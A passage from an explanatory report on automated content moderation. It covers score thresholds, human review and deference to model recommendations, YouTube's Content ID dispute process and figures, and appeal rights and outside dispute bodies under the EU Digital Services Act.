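Asking the writer a question can change the probability as well as postpone the decision. Suppose a post has a *p* of 0.5, and the system asks whether the writer is quoting someone else's words. If 90 percent of writers of permitted posts say yes, and 40 percent of violators falsely say yes, a "yes" lowers *p* to about 0.31 and a "no" raises it to about 0.86. With the original costs, the system sends the post to a reviewer after a "yes" and removes it after a "no", so about a third of such posts no longer need a review.

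Asking the uploader for context suits a film review, because the critic knows the clip's purpose and whether it is licensed. It becomes less useful if violators learn which answer to give. It is nearly worthless for intimate images, because the person who knows whether there was consent is the one in the picture, not the uploader.

### Which items a person should see

The review band sends items to people based only on their scores. In Hu's study, sending people the half of the items with the lowest confidence lowered the error rate on the rest from 17 to 8 percent for Gemma 2 and from 14 to 4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo 2 made many of its mistakes with high confidence, so it still got 25 percent of the remaining items wrong.

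Referring items to people by score can cost more than it saves. On a set of English texts, Bachar and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o mini's errors would cost $127 without human review. The best simple rule referred 331 answers, those with only a small gap between the two most likely labels, and raised the total cost to $132. Each review cost almost two-thirds as much as an error, so a review saved money only when the model was probably wrong, but most of the referred answers were right.

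They then trained a small program to predict the model's errors from signals including its token probabilities and stated confidence. The program referred only 148 items and reduced the cost to $38. It was less reliable on videos, and for the three open-weight models it did no better there than the simple rule.

One of those signals is especially useful for exceptions. Besides "yes" and "no", the model could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy didn't settle the case. The neighbor's joke, "This old ___ is fine, thanks for asking", doesn't show who is speaking, so it should go to someone who can look at the conversation. If the policy doesn't cover a case, a reviewer can only guess, so the case should go to the people who write the policy.

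#### Disagreement

Disagreement between two models can reveal errors that neither model's score does, if the models don't share a weakness. In Hu's example, Llama 3.1 and Mistral both flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, but Gemma 2 did not. An operator who compared only Llama and Mistral would have seen agreement and removed the post.

Yadav found that the commercial model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying comments that divided human raters, many of them sarcastic. Measuring the uncertainty in its answers to six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, worked much better, but this advantage disappeared on hate speech from another platform. This measure was also nearly useless for reducing the harm from errors, because a comment that splits people evenly isn't necessarily near the removal threshold.

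An operator may want to refer both likely mistakes and posts that divide readers to human reviewers, but handle them differently. One competent reviewer can usually correct a likely mistake. If half of all readers would object to a post, one reviewer's opinion does little to settle the question, so several people should judge it.

#### Exception cues

A cue is any sign that an exception may apply, such as quotation marks, the word "parody" in a title or an uploader's flag. The operator can send every item that has a cue to a person before removing it, however high its score. This catches errors among items that score above the review band, which a rule based only on scores would miss. Tonneau and colleagues found such errors even among the tweets with the highest hate scores, some of which quoted hate instead of expressing it.

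The rule adds a manageable number of reviews because it applies only to items the system is about to remove. If 8 percent of 1,000 daily removals have a cue, it adds 80 reviews a day. Violators can add cues too, but that only gets them a review. The bus post has no quotation marks, so the list of cues should include reporting verbs like "called", or the system should also ask the model whether the writer is repeating someone else's words.

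#### Reach and irreversibility

A post with ten times the usual audience may do ten times the harm if it breaks the rule, and wrongly removing it may deprive ten times as many readers. Multiplying both *W* and *L* by ten leaves the removal threshold at 0.2 but widens the review band to between 0.005 and 0.98. A person should therefore almost always review a prominent post. By the same formula, a post with less than a quarter of the usual audience never gets human review.

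That result is efficient only if *W* depends on the audience. Someone with 40 followers may lose contact with all her friends when her account disappears. The Oversight Board similarly questioned how Meta treated its most powerful users under its cross-check program, which gave some content extra review. The Board also explained that extra checks were necessary because Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99 percent accuracy would mean a million daily mistakes. It is fairer to refer posts for review by expected views than by account status, and to reserve some reviews for a random sample of small accounts.

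The last reason for referral is that an action is hard to undo. A platform can restore a deleted post in seconds, but a banned user may lose years of contacts, photographs and income. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that users who lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake often found that AI also handled their appeals. A person should decide whether to ban a user permanently, even at a very high *p*, because *W* is large.

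### Reviewers who approve the machine's answer

All of this assumes that reviewers form their own opinions. Suppose the system recommends removing a post with a *p* of 0.5, and the reviewer accepts the recommendation without thinking in a share *d* of cases and decides correctly in the rest. The expected loss with review is then 0.2 + 0.5*d*, compared with 0.5 for automatic removal. If *d* is more than 60 percent, the platform would do better without the review.

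In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how people check suggestions they believe come from an AI. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures from company reports, after deliberately introducing errors into some of the figures. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, but only 31 percent of those that took an understanding of the task's rules to spot. Missed exceptions to copyright and content rules are more like the second kind of error.

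Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The experiment didn't involve moderation. Everyone in it also saw a suggestion, so it can't show how many errors people would have missed without one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also cites this experiment, concludes that how strongly people defer in this way depends on the task, the interface and how accountable they are.

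*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes several studies in which people often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. In a laboratory experiment it cites, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Overriding an algorithm doesn't always improve the result. In another experiment, people with advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.

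The best-supported way to reduce over-reliance on the machine is to have reviewers decide before they see its answer, one of the measures *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers need a manageable workload and should give a reason whether they agree or disagree. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that if only disagreement requires an explanation, approving the machine's answer becomes the easier choice.

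A platform can measure how much reviewers defer to automated recommendations by occasionally showing them a wrong one on a post whose correct answer it knows. It should also hide the recommendation from some reviewers and compare the results. Otherwise, deference could also corrupt the calibration of the scores. If reviewers approve most removals of posts scored 0.9, and the platform uses their decisions as labels, the score will appear correct even if an exception protects many of those posts.

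### Acting first and asking first

Some decisions can't wait for a reviewer or an answer from the uploader, because certain harms spread quickly and are permanent, while the harm from a temporary removal usually isn't. Intimate images are the clearest example. If leaving up an image shared without consent is 49 times as bad as hiding a permitted one for a few hours, the threshold for hiding an image is a 0.02 probability that it was shared without consent.

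At that threshold, the system hides 49 permitted images for every violation it stops. Many people would accept this for intimate images, but only if uploaders get their images back within hours. If nobody reviews the images, they stay hidden permanently, and *W* is much larger than the value used in the calculation. A low threshold also encourages false reports.

The argument for asking a person before hiding a post is that some speech loses its value if it is delayed. A call to join a noon protest is useless at 6 p.m., so hiding it until then does as much harm as deleting it. Facebook, for example, restored a breast cancer post after the awareness campaign had ended. Similarly, a creator who can't post for two weeks may miss a rent payment, and restoring the account later doesn't undo that.

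These considerations suggest different defaults for different rules:

| Rule | What to do while in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images without consent | Hide, then review | The copies are permanent and the hiding need not be |
| Video of an attack in progress | Hide, but review news reports first | It spreads within minutes, and reporters have a good reason to show parts of it |
| Nearly complete copy of a new film | Block, unless the uploader claims a license or exception | Few exceptions cover it, and much of the loss comes early |
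| Short clip in a longer video | Ask the uploader and leave it up | An exception often applies, and money can usually compensate the owner |
| Slur with signs of quotation | Leave up, then review | Many such posts condemn the slur |
| Permanent account ban | Have a person decide first | It affects everything the user has posted, and often their income |

In a few cases, both arguments apply. Suppose a post on the morning of an election claims that a polling station has moved. Leaving the post up if it is false, or hiding it if it is true, could make people lose their votes within hours. *W* and *L* are both very large, so the removal threshold may be the same as for an ordinary post, but the review band covers nearly every value of *p*, and the platform needs someone on duty who can call the election office.

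## Designing notice and appeal

No threshold or review band catches every wrongful decision, so the people affected need a way to challenge the ones that are missed. They often know things that a reviewer can't look up, such as whether a license exists or whether two friends were joking. But an appeal process corrects an error only if the affected person notices the decision, understands it, dares to challenge it and reaches someone willing to change it.

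### From a claim to a lawsuit

An uploader who challenges a Content ID claim may go through five stages. The claimant decides the first two.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | The claim lapses |
| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | The claim lapses |
| Takedown notice | YouTube, which checks that the notice is valid | At once or after 7 days, as the claimant chooses | The video comes down |
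| Counter-notice | YouTube checks the form and the explanation, then the claimant decides whether to sue | 10 US business days | The video can return |
| Lawsuit | A court | No fixed limit | The court can rule without the silent party |

Suppose the studio has claimed the ad revenue from the ten-minute film review, and the critic believes the clip is fair use. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* lists copyright exceptions as a valid reason for a dispute, along with holding the necessary rights and a mistaken match. If the critic disputes the claim, the studio can release it, reinstate it or let it lapse. The studio can also send a formal takedown notice at any time, although YouTube describes this as very rare at the dispute stage.

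If the studio reinstates the claim, the critic may be able to appeal. The studio must then release the claim or send a takedown notice. If it schedules the removal for seven days later, the critic can cancel the appeal and leave the claim in place. Otherwise, YouTube removes the review and gives the channel a copyright strike. According to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, a strike expires after 90 days, but an account with three strikes can be terminated and all its videos removed.

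The critic can answer the takedown with a counter-notice. Under YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, the studio then has 10 business days to show that it has filed a lawsuit or, if the critic is in the United States, a claim with the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the U.S. Copyright Office. If the studio does neither, YouTube can restore the review.

No neutral party considers whether the clip is fair use unless the studio takes legal action. YouTube says it doesn't know what an uploader has licensed and can't determine what qualifies for an exception. Instead, its process makes the claimant commit to more at each stage, from an automatic claim to a legal notice to a lawsuit. The critic's risk also rises. The review stays online during the dispute and appeal, but it has to come down before the studio must choose between suing and giving up.

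If the studio uses all of its time, the process takes about seven weeks, plus the time the critic takes to respond at each stage. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* describes a shortcut for blocked videos, which nobody can watch in the meantime. The uploader can skip the 30-day stage and go directly to the stage at which the claimant can respond with a takedown notice.

#### Where the revenue waits

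If both sides of a dispute want to run ads on a video, YouTube keeps running them and holds the revenue for whoever wins. YouTube developed this arrangement because videos previously earned nothing during a dispute, even if most of their views came in the first few days.

Under YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, an uploader who disputes within five days of the claim protects all the revenue from the first day. After five days YouTube releases the held money to the claimant, and a later dispute protects only what the video earns from then on. If the review earns $20 a day and the critic notices the claim on the tenth day, the studio keeps about $200 even if it releases the claim the next morning. The claimant, by contrast, has 30 days to answer a dispute.

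### What the dispute figures show

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 percent. Van der Sar reports that 67.42 percent of the disputes ended in the uploader's favor. Uploaders who appealed after a rejection won 75 percent of the time. Only 10,698 cases reached the counter-notice stage. Fewer than 1 percent of those, or at most 106, led to a lawsuit, the only stage at which a neutral party decides the dispute.

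YouTube's more detailed figures for the second half of 2023 show where uploaders stopped.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that failed | 1,405,147 |
| Failed disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| Blocked videos taken straight to appeal | 94,343 |
| Appeals that failed | 81,833 |
| Failed appeals that ended in a removal | 13,486 |
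| Counter-notices | 2,996 |

The largest drop after the first step came when a claimant rejected a dispute. Ninety-four percent of uploaders whose disputes were rejected did not appeal, although 54 percent of all appeals succeeded. Those who did not appeal probably had weaker cases on average. But if even a quarter of them were right, claimants wrongly kept about 330,000 claims, more than three times the number that uploaders overturned on appeal.

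#### Errors that nobody disputes

Successful disputes in 2025 undid about 8.7 million Content ID claims, or 0.35 percent of the total, but that percentage is not the system's error rate.

Some of the 8.7 million claims may have been correct. YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days, and a company may ignore a dispute over a few cents of revenue even when it owns the song. The published total doesn't separate these lapsed claims from those that a claimant reviewed and released.

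The far bigger uncertainty is how many of the 2.49 billion undisputed claims were wrong. An error rate of 2 percent would add about 50 million errors, nearly six times as many as the disputes revealed, while a rate of 0.1 percent would add about 2.5 million. YouTube's published dispute figures would be the same in either case.

The number of wrongful claims can be roughly estimated from how often wronged uploaders complain. In the survey mentioned earlier, 34 percent of respondents said they would challenge a takedown they believed was a mistake. If the same share of uploaders disputed wrongful claims, and all 8.7 million reversals were deserved, there were about 25 million wrongful claims in 2025, or 1 percent of all claims. The real share is probably lower than 34 percent, because a claim usually harms the uploader less than a takedown does and because saying that one would complain is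 easier than doing it.

A failed challenge doesn't prove that the enforcement was right either. In October 2026, Media Nov Records claimed ownership of a version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" that Samantha Shokin had recorded five years earlier. The song dates from the 19th century and is in the public domain, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026). YouTube removed the video, gave Shokin a strike and rejected both of her appeals. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that Media Nov withdrew its claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media, saying that the video had received no views, although it had 125,000. Shokin's two rejected appeals would still count in the claimant's favor in a reversal rate.

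#### A worse process can have a higher reversal rate

A reversal rate also depends on who is willing to appeal. In this invented example, a platform makes 1,000 wrongful and 1,000 rightful removals under each of two appeal processes, and always decides appeals correctly.

| | Simple process | Intimidating process |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly affected users who appeal | 600 | 100 |
| Rightly affected users who appeal | 300 | 20 |
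| Reversal rate | 67% | 83% |
| Wrongful removals that remain | 400 | 900 |

The intimidating process has the higher reversal rate because only determined people with strong cases use it. A high rate can therefore mean that the original decisions were poor, the appeals were fair, or most people with a case gave up. An operator needs a random sample of unchallenged decisions to tell these apart.

### Why uploaders don't dispute

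YouTube takes the low dispute rate as a good sign, writing in its report that "although disputes are rare", the process "provides real recourse" to uploaders who use it. It adds that uploaders more often challenge actions taken through tools that more people can use. In the second half of 2023, 7.5 percent of removals requested through the public web form led to a counter-notice, compared with 1.5 percent for a version restricted to approved companies. By 2025 the web form's rate had risen to 9.9 percent.

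Restricting access to Content ID probably prevents a lot of abuse. But a takedown removes the video and brings a strike, while most Content ID claims only take the ad revenue, so people would probably dispute takedowns more often even if both were equally likely to be wrong. YouTube could separate the effect of less abuse from the effect of lower stakes by publishing dispute rates for blocking and monetizing claims made by the same owners.

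In 2024, YouTube uploaders disputed 1.13 percent of the claims that copyright owners made by hand and 0.54 percent of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Owners may be using manual claims for short or altered excerpts that the software missed, and exceptions are more likely to cover those, so the higher dispute rate doesn't necessarily mean that people make worse claims than software.

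The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) challenged YouTube's interpretation after the first of these reports, which covered early 2021. Creators had told EFF they were afraid to dispute claims even on material they had the right to use, fearing that a dispute could lead to a takedown notice, the notice could lead to a strike, and repeated strikes could end a channel they couldn't rebuild elsewhere. One music reviewer accepted every claim and lost most or all of the direct income from the videos rather than spend months fighting. Others said YouTube took much longer than 30 days to act.

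EFF didn't count how many creators felt this way, and because it campaigns on this issue, the creators who talk to it are likely to be unhappy. YouTube's own figures give some idea of the risk. In the second half of 2023, about 7.5 percent of appeals ended in a removal, while first disputes hardly ever did. Uploaders who avoid a first dispute for fear of a strike are therefore overestimating the risk, but their fear of an appeal is reasonable. A professional critic who already has two strikes would, by appealing, risk losing the whole channel over one video's ad revenue.

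Of the appeals that claimants rejected, 84 percent ended with the uploader canceling the appeal or deleting the video. These uploaders may have feared a strike, or they may have known they were in the wrong and hoped the claimant wouldn't answer.

Many people also don't understand the process. YouTube declined to forward 76 percent of the counter-notices it received for removals in that half-year because they lacked required details or didn't explain the uploader's right to use the material. In one of its examples, the uploader wrote, "I gave credit to the copyright owner", but giving credit isn't the same as having permission. An uploader who posted a review and has a good fair use argument could make the same mistake and never have that argument considered.

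None of this shows that most claims are wrong. Many uploaders know they have used somebody else's song and are happy for the owner to take the revenue if the video stays online. A low dispute rate could mean that uploaders are satisfied or that they have given up, so it is poor evidence for either.

### Appeal rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to platforms in general since February 2024, gives users rights that Content ID's process lacks. When a platform restricts a user's material or account because it considers the material unlawful or against its rules, it has to provide a statement of reasons. The statement must cover:

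- what the platform did, and where and for how long it applies;
- the facts it relied on;
- the law or rule involved, and why the material breaks it;
- whether software detected the material or made the decision;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The writer of the bus post would therefore learn that the platform had applied its rule on slurs. The act doesn't specifically require the platform to list the exceptions it considered, so the statement might not mention the one for posts that condemn a slur.

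The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them solely by automated means. Small companies are exempt from this duty. The rule allows software to make the original decision and doesn't specify how much a person has to do on a complaint. A reviewer who approves the software's recommendation after three seconds might satisfy the wording without adding any judgment.

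Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users contested 165 million decisions through these internal complaints, and that platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. These figures have the same limit as YouTube's, since they don't cover decisions that nobody contested.

#### Outside dispute bodies

Someone who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. There are now eleven of these. Their decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

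One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It doesn't take copyright cases, so it couldn't help the critic. Its newest figures, published in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), show that it received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. It overturned the platform's decision in 74 percent of cases where it could review the content, up from 59 percent in its previous report.

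The 74 percent includes complaints that a platform had left harmful material up, so it isn't a rate of wrongful removals. Scams became the largest category of eligible disputes in the second half of that year. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) states that 86 percent of reported scams that platforms had left online broke the rules. More such cases would raise the overall rate even if platforms removed no more lawful posts than before.

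The earlier Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, separates the two kinds of error.

| What the platform had done | Decisions after reviewing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content | 591 | 52% |
| Left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 52 percent figure is the most relevant to over-enforcement. It varied by rule, from 65 percent for restricted goods to zero for misinformation, where there were only 12 cases. For hate speech it was 45 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points because there were only 77 cases. In one reversal involving a written exception, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, and Meta restored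 the picture in March.

These cases are a small and unusual selection. The users were persistent enough to seek outside help, and the platforms had handed over the material. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default in 72 percent of all its decisions that year because it never received the content from the platform. Counting these default rulings would have raised the overall share of platform decisions overturned from 59 to 88 percent, but they don't show whether the user or the platform was right.

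A default decision also does little for the user, because the platform can ignore it. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but the platforms rarely supplied the post behind the suspension. Google provided two of the more than 850 items that Appeals Centre Europe requested in the year to September 2026. Even after a full review, the center often doesn't learn whether the platform carried out its decision.

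Funding creates another problem, because all eleven bodies are currently free for users and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue that fees meant to improve quality now reward quantity. A body that earns a fee per case and competes for users may also benefit from a reputation for siding with them. Content ID has the opposite problem, because the claimant judges its own claim. Sullivan and colleagues call for an empirical study of these incentives. One useful test would be to send the same disputes to several bodies and compare the results.

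The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November, found the system "operational and developing". It identified problems with fees, eligibility, the exchange of case information, how platforms tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions.

### Appeals answered by software

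In March 2026, Meta notified Camille Hanson that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used the accounts to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, and a week after she appealed, it replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin, who retells the story from the *New York Times*, describes the appeal as automated.

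The Hansons run their business from Portugal, where the DSA applies. If no person helped decide her appeal, Meta probably broke the DSA's rule against deciding complaints solely by automated means. She could also have gone to an outside dispute body, whatever Meta's reply told her about further review.

In another case, hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Meta restored the accounts only after the *Times* intervened. A model that reviewed only the posts in her accounts might have reached the same decision again, because it would not have considered the relevant fact of who had posted them.

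Meta's spokesman said its older tools, not its new AI systems, had banned the five accounts the *Times* asked about. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why appeals failed to correct the bans. Neither the press cases nor a petition with more than 60,000 signatures can show how often appeals fail in this way. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board will review Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time, which may provide more evidence.

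#### When a second model helps

An automated appeal can reverse some wrongful removals if it uses a model that doesn't make all the same errors as the first. Suppose one model wrongly removes 10 percent of permitted posts, every affected user appeals, and a second model with the same error rate decides the appeals. If the two models' errors are independent, the second repeats the mistake in a tenth of the cases, and 1 percent of permitted posts stay down. If their errors are identical, all 10 percent stay down.

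Most pairs of models fall in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of permitted posts that both get wrong is 0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation | Permitted posts that stay down | Wrongful removals that the appeal undoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

These results are optimistic because many people never appeal. If only a third appeal, even an independent second model leaves 7 percent of permitted posts down. The second model can also restore posts that break the rules.

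The two models' errors on exceptions are likely to be strongly correlated. Nothing in "This old ___ is fine, thanks for asking" shows that the writer is the neighbor herself, and a model from a different company or a person given the same text would lack that fact too. The user's explanation supplies it, so the same model with her explanation may decide better than a different model without it. She could be lying, so the appeal process has to include a request for evidence or a person's review of the conversation.

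An operator should test an appeal model on posts that human reviewers have confirmed the first model wrongly removed, rather than rely on its overall accuracy. A model that judges 90 percent of ordinary posts correctly, but only 40 percent of these wrongly removed ones, will reject most justified appeals.

### Design choices and what they cost

#### What the notice explains and asks

A useful notice names the rule and the words or seconds of video that triggered it. It also states whether software made the decision, which exceptions exist and the risks of challenging the decision. For the bus post, it might read: "Our software removed this post because it contains a slur. Our rules allow you to quote a slur to report or condemn it. If that is what you were doing, tell us here." The person who wrote the post could answer in a minute without reading the policy.

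Specific notices also help people evade the rules. A spammer who learns which phrase triggered a removal will change it. An operator can reasonably give less detail for spam and fraud, where few exceptions apply, than for speech rules and copyright. An explanation written by a language model may be plausible but have nothing to do with the actual reason for the decision.

A field for claiming an exception works best with factual questions. "Do you discuss the clip in your video, and where?" gets more useful information than "Do you claim fair use?", because people who think crediting the owner is enough are likely to answer yes to the second question. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reported that YouTube introduced more specific choices in August for another kind of claim, which concerns AI-generated likenesses of people. Fixed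 categories make disputes easier to sort and count, but they need an "other" option with space for text for exceptions nobody foresaw.

#### What happens in the meantime

Keeping material up during a dispute protects uploaders who turn out to be right, but it harms owners and victims when the uploader is wrong. In 2025, claimants rejected about 4.2 million Content ID disputes. If most of those rejections were justified, keeping every disputed video online for another month would do real harm to copyright owners. Holding the ad revenue reduces the harm to a song's owner but does nothing for someone whose private images are online.

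Platforms can decide what happens to content and revenue during a dispute by comparing harms, as they do when setting the removal threshold, but now also taking into account that the user has claimed an exception. As under German law, a platform could keep a longer video containing a short clip online if the uploader flags the clip as permitted, and withdraw this option from people who repeatedly misuse it. For revenue, the least burdensome improvement is to hold the money for 30 days instead of five, which would delay payments to rightful owners by a few weeks.

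#### Who decides, and how quickly

Having a neutral party decide disputes would fix the most obvious flaw in Content ID's process. Spending ten minutes on each of the 12.8 million disputes would take trained reviewers about 2.1 million hours a year, or around 1,260 full-time employees. Reviewing only the disputes that claimants reject would take about 410 employees. Both staffing estimates are probably too low, because more people would dispute claims if they trusted the process.

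YouTube objects that it can't determine who owns a work or whether an exception applies. This is convincing for private licenses, which a reviewer may be unable to verify, but less so for exceptions, because platforms already judge satire and condemnation under their own speech rules. The stronger objection is that in the United States, a host that sides with an uploader and refuses a valid takedown notice loses its legal protection from damages for that video. YouTube could avoid much of this risk by using neutral reviewers only for Content ID claims, before anyone has sent a formal notice. If the reviewer rejected a claim, YouTube could decline to collect money for the owner, who could still use the DMCA.

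A deadline prevents a claimant from winning by delay, but a very short one encourages careless rejections. The outcome when a claimant misses the deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Content ID favors the uploader in that case, which gives claimants a reason to respond but also gives large claimants a reason to reject every dispute automatically. Requiring a specific reply to the uploader's explanation would make automatic rejection harder, though claimants could now generate such replies easily with a language model.

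#### Penalties for false claims

An uploader who abuses YouTube's dispute process can be penalized, and one who loses an appeal can get a strike. YouTube also terminates tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools, and it can revoke a copyright owner's access to Content ID. But a claimant whose errors look careless rather than malicious may only have to return the money.

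Suppose a claimant makes 10 cents from each wrongful claim and returns it whenever the uploader disputes. If one uploader in 200 disputes, the claimant keeps 99.5 percent of the money, and YouTube would have to charge about $20 for each lost dispute to make wrongful claims unprofitable. If one uploader in three disputed, 20 cents would be enough. Making disputes easier and safer therefore also makes a modest penalty effective, because more uploaders would dispute.

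A penalty of $20 per error could deter small labels from making valid claims. A fairer approach would tolerate occasional mistakes and suspend automatic claiming when an owner loses an unusually large share of disputes. The DSA similarly requires platforms to suspend the processing of notices or complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. But an owner could keep its share of lost disputes low by releasing claims only when the uploader seems likely to persist, so the platform should also check a sample of undisputed claims.

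#### Using reversals to correct the system

Using overturned claims to correct the matching system can help uploaders who never dispute. If one bad reference file causes wrongful claims on 1,000 videos, and each uploader independently has a 1 in 200 chance of disputing, the probability of at least one dispute is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. That dispute can help all 1,000 uploaders if it leads someone to inspect the reference file. When the platform instead treats each dispute as a private disagreement, the claimant releases only the few disputed claims and keeps the revenue from the rest.

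YouTube has part of this mechanism. It uses staff and software to look for suspicious reference files, and asks the owner to exclude the bad segment, withdraw the file or request another review. If the owner doesn't answer, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it. Meta lacked a comparable check in the case of the Colombian police cartoon.

The platform has to know why a decision was reversed before it can correct others. If the critic wins because the clip is fair use, the studio's reference is still valid, and deleting it would release the claims on pirated copies of the film. If a pianist wins because Chopin's music is in the public domain, the same error probably affects other pianists. A successful appeal over the bus post might mean that the model misses condemnation when there are no quotation marks, which staff could test on similar posts. If a claim merely lapses,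 the platform doesn't learn the reason. The lapse may justify inspecting the reference, but the platform shouldn't use the lapse as a training label.
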